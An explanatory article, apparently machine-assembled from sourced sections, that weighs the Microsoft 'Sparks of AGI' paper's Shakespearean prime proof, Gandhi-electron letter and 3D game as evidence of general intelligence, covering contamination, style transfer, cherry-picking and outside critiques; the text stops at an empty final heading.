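# GPT-4's Shakespearean proof, Gandhi letter and 3D game as evidence of general intelligence

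## What did the researchers ask GPT-4 to do, and what did they say it showed?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it in March 2023. That same month, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, released a 155-page paper on an early version of the model, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the model showed the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine able to do the broad range of intellectual work that people can do. Part of their case rested on interdisciplinary composition, which means joining knowledge or skills from different fields in one output. Three examples were a proof about prime numbers in the form of a Shakespearean play, a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi supports an electron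 for US president, and a 3D game that GPT-4 wrote in JavaScript from one request.

### The model and the team

In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio episode about the Microsoft team, David Kestenbaum explained in plain terms how such a model works. In training, the program gets a line of text with the last word missing, guesses the word, and adjusts its internal arithmetic according to whether the guess was right. Afterwards it writes in the same way, producing one word, adding it to the text so far, and calculating the next. This procedure isn't specific to plays, letters or games, which is why the team found the results so surprising.

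Microsoft's researchers first saw GPT-4 at a demonstration in September 2022. A limited number of them got access soon afterwards under non-disclosure agreements, and a small group met every Friday to compare findings. According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they had about six months with an unrestricted version while working to build GPT-4 into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned this version for the public by training it further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and similar output. The version also handled only text, which Ece Kamar, one of the researchers, described to This American Life as "Text in text out". To make an image, it had to write code for another program to render, which is how the team got its well-known drawing of a unicorn.

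By the spring of 2023, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Fortune (2023) reported in mid-March that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. BigDATAwire warned of possible bias, since an early claim to AGI could improve the company's image whether or not it was true. That is a good reason to examine the evidence closely, though it doesn't show that the team was wrong. Some of the team were also skeptical at first. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had regarded such models as correlation machines and worried about how much Microsoft was spending on them.

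### The play, the letter and the game

The play grew out of an earlier request for a poem. The Times reported that one of the first things the team did was ask GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). The standard proof, which goes back to Euclid, starts by multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result's prime factors are missing from the list. Therefore, no finite list can contain every prime.

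The researchers then asked GPT-4 to prove the same theorem in a different form. They told it to write the proof like a Shakespeare play, as "a dialogue between two parties" who disagree about it. Mishra (2023) copied this request from the Sparks paper in *An Euclidean coincidence*, and the same wording appears in Prompting Guide's *Proof of Infinite Primes in Shakespeare Style*, part of a public collection of prompts. GPT-4 returned a rhymed exchange in which one speaker doubts the theorem and the other persuades the doubter.

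This request is harder than it looks because the mathematics has to be correct, the language has to sound Elizabethan, and the argument has to be split between two people who disagree. A textbook proof has no opponent, so the writer has to find the places where a sceptic would object and give the sceptic something sensible to ask.

The Times reported that the team asked for a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron as a US presidential candidate. Prompting Guide's *Interdisciplinary Tasks with LLMs* includes a matching prompt, which opens "Write a supporting letter to Kasturba Gandhi for Electron, a subatomic particle" and ends "as a US presidential candidate by Mahatma Gandhi". The writer has to connect the physics of the electron to things Gandhi cared about, turn that connection into a reason to vote for the electron, and phrase it as a husband might to his wife. A reader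 can judge whether the connections are apt, but can't check the letter for correctness as they could a proof.

Prompting Guide also prints the code for sending this prompt to GPT-4, and the request contains only that sentence. Researchers call such a task zero-shot because the request gives an instruction but no worked examples. The Sparks team emphasized this in its abstract, quoted by BigDATAwire, which describes GPT-4 as solving novel and difficult tasks "without needing any special prompting".

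The 3D game was also zero-shot, since it came from one request. It got less public discussion than the verse, and doesn't appear in the Times article or Bubeck's long podcast interview of March 2023. BigDATAwire reported a related test, in which the researchers had GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT each write JavaScript code to produce a painting in the style of Kandinsky. Unlike a letter, code can be tested by running it, so a game that doesn't start has failed even if its code looks fluent.

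The paper includes similar combinations, such as a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models and a program that estimates a person's risk of diabetes. To the Times's reporter, the results seemed to show an understanding of politics, physics, history, medicine and several other fields, and an ability to combine them.

### Why the team chose unusual requests

Researchers usually measure machine learning systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) why his team moved away from them. His main worry was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing that data, and outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. Bubeck's example was BIG-bench,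 a large suite of tests from Google. Its designers had put an identifying code in the files so that anyone could check whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that its training data had included all of BIG-bench. The code shows only that the training data included some text containing it, but that is enough to make BIG-bench unreliable as a test of GPT-4.

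Bubeck also objected that exams for people carry hidden assumptions about who is taking them. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on one set of Amazon questions it beat every human user of the website. But no such interview checks whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people do, whereas GPT-4 started every session with no memory of earlier ones. Bubeck also found the existing benchmarks too easy and badly suited to open-ended work. If a benchmark asks for a positive film review and supplies a human's review as the reference answer, GPT-4 may write something quite different that is either better or worse, and comparing the two texts won't show which.

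So the team looked for requests that nobody had made before. Bubeck told This American Life that they wanted to ask for something "not on the internet". One attempt was a puzzle about stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They could also easily create a new request by combining distant subjects. People have written a lot about primes and a lot of imitation Shakespeare, but very little that combines the two. Each added condition makes an existing match less likely. The team asked for a letter from Gandhi to Kasturba about a subatomic particle's run for US president, and it is reasonable to assume that no such letter existed for GPT-4 to copy.

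On this reasoning, if GPT-4 could not have copied the whole, it must have put it together from parts, and to do that well it must have some grasp of what the parts are and how they fit. The Times quoted the team as seeing a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills. The Register (2023) quoted a similar conclusion, that GPT-4 "can manipulate complex concepts, which is a core aspect of reasoning".

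It seems safe to infer from the lack of an existing copy that GPT-4 assembled its answers, but much less safe to infer that it understood them. Bubeck said that when the team first tried GPT-4 on mathematical puzzles and the analysis of poetry, they kept wondering whether the answers were already online, or whether the model was "just doing some kind of pattern matching" and picking up a little structure. An unusual request makes memorization (reproducing text, or a close variant of it, from the training data) implausible. It is much weaker evidence against pattern matching, since a system could in principle combine the pattern of a proof with the pattern of a Shakespearean quarrel without understanding either very deeply.

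Ronen Eldan, another member of the team, illustrated this second suspicion with a story. His wife, a psychologist, once met a mathematician who described his research to her, and she replied with a technical phrase she had picked up from Eldan. The phrase happened to be exactly right, and the man took her for a colleague. Eldan expected language models to be bluffing in the same way, with each new version lasting a little longer before someone exposed it. He changed his mind after spending days discussing advanced mathematics with GPT-4. For Bubeck, the turning point was the unicorn. Neither man credited his change of mind to the three examples discussed here, although the rhyming proof had startled Bubeck.

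Bubeck also offered a reason why next-word prediction might produce a system that can combine ideas, based on an earlier and much smaller experiment at Microsoft. His team trained one neural network on systems of linear equations, and another on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. The network trained only on equations could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four or five. The network also trained on Wikipedia could solve those too. Bubeck thought the varied data had forced it to learn more general principles, which it could then combine to solve the task. He rejected the explanation that it had simply found Wikipedia's article on solving equations. By the same reasoning, he thought GPT-4's training data was so varied that intelligence was the only structure that could make sense of all of it.

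Bubeck called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and a reasonable hypothesis, which seems about right. Getting from three variables to five is a form of generality, meaning competence at tasks unlike those in training, but it falls far short of writing a play. Bubeck did not think observing GPT-4 would be enough to close that gap either. He compared studying large language models to staring at a waterfall, which is not how anyone works out the phases of water, and said the field needed small controlled experiments.

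### How much they claimed

The team took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna looked up the statement and objected to it strongly. They considered it racist, as it also contains the claim that racial groups differ in average IQ. Their complaint about the paper's choice of source is fair, though a reader can accept the list of abilities without the rest of the statement.

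Bender's other objection applies more directly to the play and the letter. She argued that the paper lacks construct validity, meaning a reason to believe that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam may measure something about a future lawyer, but nobody had shown that it measures anything comparable in a language model. Bubeck had made nearly the same point about exams and took it as a reason to invent stranger tests. But those tests need validating too, and nobody had established what writing a good letter on behalf of an electron measures, in a person or a machine.

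The researchers qualified their claim more than the title suggests. In the abstract, they said only that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The Decoder, a news site, quoted a further passage in which they denied that GPT-4 is perfect at what it does, that it comes close to doing anything a human can do, or that it has motives or goals of its own. The Times nevertheless defined AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do", one of the senses the team had ruled out. Some of the quarrel that followed was about a claim the paper doesn't make. The researchers are partly to blame, since Bubeck announced the paper on Twitter with the words "time to face it", and he and Lee told the Times they had chosen "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that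 same month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

In the podcast interview, Bubeck accepted a distinction between lowercase and uppercase AGI. He thought GPT-4 had the lowercase kind because it could discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. He said it still lacked the memory between sessions and the ability to learn new concepts permanently that the uppercase kind would need. He also said that it could not plan. If it was given a short sum and asked which single digit to change to alter the result in a certain way, it would pick a digit at random and then justify the choice. He argued that general intelligence does not require coping with every environment or finding the best possible course of action, since people do neither.

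These are large gaps by the standard of the 1994 list, which includes planning, learning quickly and learning from experience. GPT-4 could learn quickly only within a session, for instance by using a software tool that someone had just made up and described to it. Later attempts to measure progress towards AGI have reached similar conclusions. *A Definition of AGI*, a framework from October 2025, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% on that scale and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness of current systems.

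Bubeck said that proving a theorem no human knew how to prove would leave no room for argument. GPT-4 could not do this, and its Shakespearean play falls well short of that standard because the proof its speakers argue over is more than two thousand years old. Later models did prove new theorems, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), to which Bubeck contributed, has a chapter of new research-level results. By then he had left Microsoft for OpenAI, where the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck* profile lists him on the technical staff.

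## Was this more than familiar material in a new style?

GPT-4 could have produced the play, the letter and the game in at least three ways. It could have memorized them, though the Microsoft team chose unusual requests to try to rule this out. It could also have used style transfer, in which case it would have put a well-known proof into old-fashioned verse. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes style transfer as changing the style of a text while preserving its content. The Microsoft team favoured a third explanation, that GPT-4 combined two things in a new way and could do so only because it understood both.

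These accounts predict different things. If GPT-4 memorized the play, there should be an original with mostly the same lines. If it used style transfer, there need not be an original, but the mathematics should be standard, and a reader should be able to remove every "thou" and "dost" without losing anything. If GPT-4 understood both parts, each should affect the other. The quarrel in the play should be about something difficult in the proof, and Gandhi's reasons for supporting the electron should depend on facts about electrons.

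A good imitation doesn't by itself show that a model did more than reuse familiar material. Gupta and Ishihara gave six language models available in January 2026 samples of Amazon reviews by each of 100 people, and asked for new reviews in the same person's style. Gemini 3 Pro passed their test of authorship 29% of the time with a simple prompt and 36% with a more detailed one, while the other five models passed between 0% and 3% of the time. But Gemini was mostly copying: its reviews had about 700 exact sentence matches with the samples under each prompt, compared with only 58 when each person's real reviews were compared with one another. Gemini copied from the prompt and not from its training data, but GPT-4 may have copied from its own training data, and outsiders couldn't check without access to that data.

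### The proof inside the play

Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on a finite list, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and adds one:

Q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Q is one more than the product of the listed primes, so dividing Q by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. Q's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list.

GPT-4's version, which Mishra reprinted in full, is a proof by contradiction. The first speaker supposes that there is a largest prime, P, then multiplies all the primes from two to P and adds one to get Q. The second speaker, until now the doubter, sees that no smaller prime divides Q, concludes that Q is prime, and accepts that P was not the largest. This outline is valid, and anyone who knows the proof can fill in the missing steps.

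Someone who doesn't already know the proof would have more trouble following it. Neither speaker mentions the key step, that dividing Q by a listed prime leaves a remainder of 1. The second speaker just asserts that Q "can't divide by any prime". The first speaker introduces the added one as a way "to make the proof more watertight", as if the product alone would nearly do. But the proof depends on adding one, because every prime up to P divides the product of those primes.

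The claim that Q is prime also needs care. It follows if P is the largest prime, because a composite Q would need a smaller prime factor and none of the primes up to P divides it. Without that false assumption, Q can be composite. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof still works, since 59 and 509 are both primes missing from the list, but a reader of the play could easily conclude that this method always produces a new prime. Strictly, GPT-4 made no error here, because the speaker is still reasoning under the assumption, but the play includes no warning for the reader.

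I think the doubter's questions are more informative than any of these gaps.

The doubter asks how the other speaker can be so sure, and later how he will build Q. Both questions would fit a play about almost any theorem. Instead of asking the obvious question, why no prime can divide Q, the doubter stops doubting and finishes the proof himself. The team had requested an argument between two parties, but their disagreement adds nothing to the mathematics, which is what we would expect from style transfer.

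GPT-4's answer to the earlier request for a rhyming proof is more rigorous. It also skips the remainder, but it reaches a contradiction by claiming that the new number has no prime factors, when every number has one. The two proofs reach different contradictions, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't reproducing a single text, though it could still have blended many versions from its training data.

The missing remainder is also weaker evidence against understanding than it looks, because short verse leaves things out. In 2005 the mathematician Brian Beasley published a version of the proof in the manner of Robert Frost, which Futility Closet's *Reverie* (2016) reprinted. Beasley multiplies the primes, adds one, and goes straight to the claim that no prime will divide the result. He also leaves out the remainder, and nobody would conclude that he didn't know about it.

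### Had anyone done this before?

Soon after the paper came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that the rhyming proof was an easy task for a language model. He argued that Euclid's proof must appear many times in the training data, so GPT-4 only had to turn known text into rhyme. He thought the variations on it were similar, and suggested that getting GPT-4 to write a poem that doesn't rhyme would be a real challenge.

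People had been putting this proof into verse for years. In *The infinity of primes (proof as poem)*, Mishra (2010) wrote a version from memory, then checked it against published proofs and found "subtle but critical mistakes" in it. His corrected poem includes the remainder and deals separately with the cases where the new number is prime and where it is composite. So GPT-4 was vague in places where people also make mistakes.

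Ben Orlin's *A Fight with Euclid* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2013) is a closer precedent. In this rhymed argument, the narrator insists that the primes must end and Euclid talks him out of it. Orlin even calls the largest prime p and the new number q. The similarities aren't good evidence of copying, since p and q are common letters in mathematics, the two texts share no lines, and Orlin gives the remainder that GPT-4 left out. But a rhymed quarrel over Euclid's proof was not a new idea in 2023, and GPT-4 mainly added the Shakespearean flavour.

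Orlin's poem also shows how form and content can help each other. His Euclid appears to give in, saying "Suppose you're right", and the narrator gloats. But Euclid is starting a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opponent's claim in order to refute it, so his apparent surrender is both a turn in the plot and a step in the proof. GPT-4's play has no moment that does both.

Still, Mowshowitz's objection makes the task sound easier than it was. In February 2023, Mishra (2023), in *ChatGPT3 writes a Mathematical Proof (in verse)*, described giving ChatGPT the same rhyming task, and it took three attempts:

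- In the first poem, ChatGPT multiplied the largest prime by itself, added one, and declared the result prime. This can't work, since the square of an odd number plus one is always even.
- When Mishra asked for a correction, he got a poem about the theorem with no proof in it.
- After another nudge, ChatGPT produced a mostly sound argument, though it rhymed "proof" with "proof".

ChatGPT had presumably seen Euclid's proof many times too, so if having the proof in the training data were enough, it should have succeeded on the first try. Putting a proof into verse without breaking it is evidently a separate skill, and GPT-4 was better at it. But part of the improvement may just be better recall. *Bits of Grass* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) asked three OpenAI models for the text of ten Walt Whitman poems, five times each. On average, GPT-4's answers were 73% similar to the originals,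 compared with 58% for the model behind ChatGPT and 24% for an older version of GPT-3.5. More reliable recall of a proof's steps would leave more of a model's capacity for the rhymes.

### Shakespeare who rhymes

The play also fails Mowshowitz's challenge. Shakespeare usually wrote in iambic pentameter (The Marginalian, *Shakespeare and the Number 14, or Why Poetry and Mathematics Belong Together*, 2012), and most of the verse in his plays is unrhymed. GPT-4 wrote four-beat lines, mostly in rhymed couplets. Shakespeare did use short rhyming lines for the witches in *Macbeth*, but they are an odd choice for two people debating arithmetic. The team's earlier request for rhyme could have influenced the play if they made both requests in one session.

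More likely, GPT-4 tended to write this way regardless of the request. Sawicki and colleagues had it write 300 poems in the style of Whitman, who didn't rhyme or use regular four-line stanzas. Most of the poems did both, and GPT-4 usually kept doing so even after they told it to stop. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell GPT-4's poems from Whitman's, and it got 200 out of 200 right. Including 17 real Whitman poems in the request barely helped, since the classifier still made only one mistake in 200. But when they tested an older GPT-3 model with extra training on Whitman, the classifier was right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

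In the recall test, GPT-4 recited several of Whitman's poems almost perfectly, yet it could not write like him. Memorizing an author and imitating one seem to be fairly separate abilities, at least in this model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports a similar pattern across 24 poetic forms and about 40 subjects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defaulted to rhymed iambic quatrains, sometimes even when the request called for something else.

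So the play's Shakespearean style looks like period vocabulary added to GPT-4's ordinary verse, which is not an especially deep kind of style transfer. Still, it was new for a general chatbot to do even this much reliably. Researchers had been building systems to imitate canonical authors since at least 2017, but in December 2022 *ByGPT5*, a paper on a model made specially for poetry, found that ChatGPT put rhymes in arbitrary places when asked for a particular scheme. In the paper's small comparison, an automatic scorer rated ChatGPT's rhyming above the specialized model's only 15% of the time.

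### The letter

The letter is harder to explain as style transfer, because there is no standard text to restyle. GPT-4 had precedents for Gandhi's voice and for the physics of electrons, but not for a letter combining them, so it had to find the letter's reasons itself.

Material for the Gandhi letter may have been easy to find. In January 2023, the Indian news site The Quint asked ChatGPT to write speeches as leaders of the independence movement (*We Asked ChatGPT To Write Republic Day 2023 Speeches As Gandhi, Ambedkar*). The Gandhi speech mentions nonviolence, love and the poor, and The Quint thought it generic but broadly right. It also has Gandhi praising "our founding fathers", which is strange because Indians call Gandhi himself the Father of the Nation.

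The speeches look less original side by side. Gandhi calls for a nation "truly free, truly independent, and truly united", while Nehru, Ambedkar and Patel all want one that is "truly free, truly just, and truly united". Nehru and Ambedkar share several sentences almost word for word. ChatGPT did vary some details sensibly. Ambedkar, who campaigned against caste discrimination, speaks about Dalits and ends with "Jai Bhim", while the others say "Jai Hind". But ChatGPT seems to have written one general patriotic speech and added a few of each speaker's known concerns.

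A letter supporting the electron could work the same way, combining a stock endorsement with some facts about electrons and some words associated with Gandhi. We could rule this out if the letter gave reasons that depend on both subjects at once. For example, it could use the fact that all electrons have exactly the same charge to make a point about equality between castes. A simple check would be to replace the electron with a neutron. If only the name had to change, the letter's argument didn't depend on the physics of the electron.

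Later research gives little reason to trust the voice, either. Savoy (2025), in *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, compared 38 real State of the Union addresses, by six presidents from Reagan to Biden, with 370 imitations from GPT-3.5 and another 370 from GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. He made the task easy. Each request named the president and the year, listed suitable topics, and included the real address for that year. The imitations were still only about a tenth as long as the originals, and they differed in many small habits:

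| Measure in Savoy's speeches | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Real presidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We", "us", "our" and similar | 6.93% | 8.30% | 4.22% |
| "She", "he" and similar | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| Words for positive emotions | 7.34% | 7.21% | 4.33% |
| Words of six letters or more | 40.1% | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Average words per sentence | 21.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

GPT-4o came close on sentence length but missed on most of the other measures. Savoy then measured the overall distance between texts by adding up the differences in how often each word appears, after adjusting for length. The speeches fell into three separate clusters, one for each model and one for the real presidents, so GPT-4o's Reagan speeches were closer to its Biden speeches than to Reagan's own. Within the GPT-4o cluster, the Republicans grouped together and so did the Democrats, which shows some real imitation, but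 the model's own style had a much stronger effect.

Alsadhan (2026) got a similar result in *Decoding AI Authorship* with less help in the prompt. Given only a name and a topic, GPT-4o and two rival models wrote poems in the style of Whitman and Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Trump and Obama. The imitations matched the real authors fairly well on readability and sentence complexity, but a classifier using just eight features could still distinguish them from the real texts. The most useful feature was how predictable the text was to another language model.

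These studies are only indirectly relevant to the Gandhi letter. Savoy thinks such detection needs more than about 2,000 words, far longer than an ordinary letter, and a reader can enjoy a good pastiche without measuring its pronoun use. But the studies do suggest that a letter needs little more than the right topics and a few stock phrases to sound like Gandhi to a casual reader. If GPT-4's letter is evidence of understanding, that evidence has to come from the reasons it gives rather than its style.

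### The game

Style transfer doesn't really apply to the game, since GPT-4 wasn't restating anything. The comparable worry is that it assembled familiar pieces of code, which were plentiful, since games are a common exercise for people learning JavaScript. The game is also the least unusual combination of the three, because programmers routinely combine graphics with rules and controls, while people usually keep proofs and Shakespearean verse apart.

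Earlier language models had also written games. *Building games and apps entirely through natural language using OpenAI's code-davinci model* (Mayne, March 2022) presented examples made with an earlier OpenAI model for writing code, including a minimal version of *Legend of Zelda*, a five-letter word game, tic-tac-toe and a virtual-reality maze builder. Simon Willison, in a post of the same title, described the results as entire working JavaScript programs and games. Mayne worked for OpenAI, according to Vice's *This Tool Lets You Program an Entire App With One Voice Command*, so he had early experience with these models and a reason to show them at their best.

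Mayne was still doing a good part of the program's design, which the model turned into code, as his advice to readers shows. He recommended numbering the instructions, creating the program's logic before its buttons and menus, and telling the model to write a function that generates a long list instead of asking for the list itself. If the result was wrong, he suggested running the same prompt a few more times.

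Outsiders who tried GPT-4 in March 2023 often worked in a similar way. In *Watch a Blizzard game director code a game using nothing but ChatGPT*, Endicott reported on a user named Reshi who made a 3D space game without knowing JavaScript. Reshi used GPT-4 with the coding platform Replit, the image generator Midjourney and another language model, Claude. Getting a working 3D game from a single request is a clear advance on this, because the drawing, controls and rules have to work together without anyone fixing them between steps. Copying fragments from different programs wouldn't be enough, because they rarely fit together unchanged. How much of the design was GPT-4's own depends on how much the team specified in the request.

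## Were the examples selected, and could outsiders check them?

Accounts of the play, the letter and the game describe one finished version of each. They don't mention how many attempts the team made, or which other unusual requests went badly, so the examples could have been cherry-picked. A researcher can cherry-pick by making the same request many times and showing only the best answer, or by trying many different requests and showing only the ones the model handled well.

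### Keeping the best answer

Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same request can get a good answer one minute and a bad one the next. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces something worth publishing in one attempt out of five, a researcher who asks ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one such result.

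Three examples are weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 71% chance of producing all three if it gets ten attempts at each. That is close to the 73% chance for a model that succeeds 90% of the time but gets only one attempt at each. Someone who sees only the finished pieces can't tell which of these models wrote them.

In February 2023, ChatGPT's third attempt at a rhyming proof was mostly sound. If Mishra had printed only that poem, ChatGPT would have looked much better at the task than it was.

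None of this shows that the Microsoft team hid failures, but without a count of attempts we can't rule out selection. The team did report success rates for arithmetic. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted from the paper, they said that when GPT-4 wrote out its intermediate steps, its accuracy was 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. Arithmetic is easier to score because a program can check the answers, while a person has to read each play, but reading ten short plays wouldn't have taken long.

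OpenAI was more explicit about its own examples. Hanna pointed out on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that in the GPT-4 "system card", a document about the model's risks, OpenAI admitted to cherry-picking the examples and said they were not zero-shot. Readers of the system card therefore have reason not to treat those examples as typical.

### Keeping the right requests

Mowshowitz wrote that the opening tasks almost seemed chosen from the areas where GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been most impressive. If so, they would show GPT-4 at its best but reveal little about how much it had improved on GPT-3.5.

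Repeating the published requests wouldn't show whether the examples were selected. Suppose a team tries 100 unusual combinations, and the model always succeeds at 40 and always fails at the other 60. If the team publishes three of the 40, anyone who repeats those three will see the model succeed every time, and may conclude that it can combine almost anything. To find the failures, an outsider would have to choose the tasks differently, for example by drawing them at random from a list fixed in advance.

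The older model, ChatGPT, did badly on at least one of the team's requests, the stacking puzzle with the nine eggs. It suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on top of the nail, according to This American Life. GPT-4 put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square. But a task that shows a dramatic improvement is also attractive to publish, so this example is a better response to Mowshowitz's specific complaint than to the general worry about selection.

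Such selection can happen without dishonesty. In meetings like those the team held on Fridays, people are likely to talk about the unicorn and forget the dull failures. The team also had sensible reasons for giving up fixed benchmarks, but benchmarks have the advantage that someone else has already chosen the questions.

The researchers acknowledge in their introduction that their approach is subjective and informal and may not satisfy rigorous standards of scientific evaluation, as Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in the Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. He called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches".

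Sap is right that the title fits poorly with the admission. But informal testing can be useful, and researchers can report it thoroughly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has run informal experiments on language models for years, including one on ChatGPT's metre and rhyme. His list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, includes complete results or additional material for some of them, so readers can see more than the best answers.

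The larger problem is how much the Microsoft team concluded from its informal tests. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", as quoted in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). That seems a fair description of the play and the letter, which are interesting whether or not anyone calls them sparks of AGI. Ringer later co-wrote *Position: Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the term is too contested to help researchers choose good goals.

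### A model that outsiders couldn't use

Repeating the tests could have settled much of this, but other researchers couldn't do so because the team had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. The Times reported that outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims, and that Microsoft considered the public version less powerful.

Outsiders could test only the public GPT-4, not the stronger, earlier version that Microsoft's team had used, so any outside test was one-sided. A good Shakespearean proof from the public model supported the team, since the earlier version could presumably do the same. But if the proof was bad, Microsoft could say that the earlier version would have done better, and nobody outside could check.

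Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of such claims, thought the secrecy about training data was an even deeper problem. The day after the paper appeared, he called it a press release "masquerading as science". He argued that the central question about a model like GPT-4 is whether it can generalize to cases unlike those in its training data. Researchers can't answer that without knowing what the training data contained, and OpenAI hadn't told them. He also reported a warning from Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, a test could stop being new to the model once someone had tried it.

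Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he and the other Microsoft researchers didn't know exactly what data GPT-4 was trained on either, so even they could only guess how original the play was.

Marcus went too far, though, in saying that the claim could not be tested at all. A researcher can change a task so that a memorized answer is useless. The team did this with the unicorn, as This American Life described. They deleted the horn from GPT-4's drawing code, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the code to a new session of GPT-4, which put the horn back on the head. A unicorn drawing in the training data wouldn't explain that very well. The team could have tested the play similarly by giving the doubter a specific objection to raise.

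Even with access to the model, outsiders would have had some difficulty checking the examples. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, list prompt sensitivity among the difficulties of evaluating language models, alongside contamination and construct validity. Prompt sensitivity means that small changes in the wording of a request can change the quality of the answer. A request for a play might succeed with one wording and fail with another, so researchers need to vary the request as well as repeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that closed models make results even harder to reproduce.

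### Why impressive output is easy to misread

Even with a full record of attempts, someone would have to decide what a good play shows about the system that wrote it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told the Times that everybody anthropomorphizes complicated machines, including the people who work on them. She thought it was unclear whether GPT-4 produced its text through anything like human reasoning.

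In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck called anthropomorphizing these systems "a big danger", but he also talked about developing a relationship with GPT-4 and being disappointed that it didn't remember the good times. He said of intelligence that "we recognize it when we see it". If Gopnik is right, that is the kind of judgement we should trust least when a machine writes a charming letter.

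Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, tried to show how easily researchers can misread such evidence. Their paper deals with patterns inside models rather than the text they write, and it isn't a direct reply to the Microsoft team. Its main target is a 2023 study that claimed language models had learned maps of the world. That study used linear probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers inside a neural network.

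Altmeyer and colleagues got a similar result from a small network they never trained. They gave it data on 4,217 places, including noisy versions of each place's coordinates, mixed in with 490 columns of random numbers. A probe could still use the network's internal numbers to draw a rough world map, including places they had held back from the probe. Their point was that a probe can often recover information that was put into a network, whether or not the network understands anything.

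They made the same point with the interest rates on US government bonds. A standard method for summarizing data reduced the rates to two main patterns, which closely matched the average level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists regularly use this method, and nobody claims that it understands the bond market.

In one experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues used a language model that other researchers had trained to sort sentences from the US Federal Reserve into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" (favouring low rates) and neutral. They found that probes could predict inflation from the model's internal numbers about as well as a simple forecasting method. Then they tried sentences about actual birds, such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". The probe predicted higher inflation from sentences about growing numbers of hawks and lower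 inflation from sentences about falling numbers of doves. The effect was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

The bird test has a selection problem too. For each category of ten sentences, the researchers wrote five, had ChatGPT suggest more, sorted the candidates by the probe's predictions, and picked another five by hand. Choosing sentences after seeing their scores could easily exaggerate the effect. But the researchers disclosed all this and printed the sentences. They also released their code and results in *Software and data underlying the publication* (Altmeyer, Liem and colleagues, 2025), so anyone who doubts their choice of sentences can test others, which outsiders could not do with the early GPT-4.

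Altmeyer and colleagues use these experiments to argue that researchers should treat AGI as a hypothesis that needs strong evidence, and should ask how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false. For the three examples, this means asking how often a system with shallow or unreliable abilities would produce pieces this good, given the number of attempts. There isn't a good answer unless that number is known. The experiments don't show that GPT-4 lacked understanding when it wrote the play.

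### What the successes still establish

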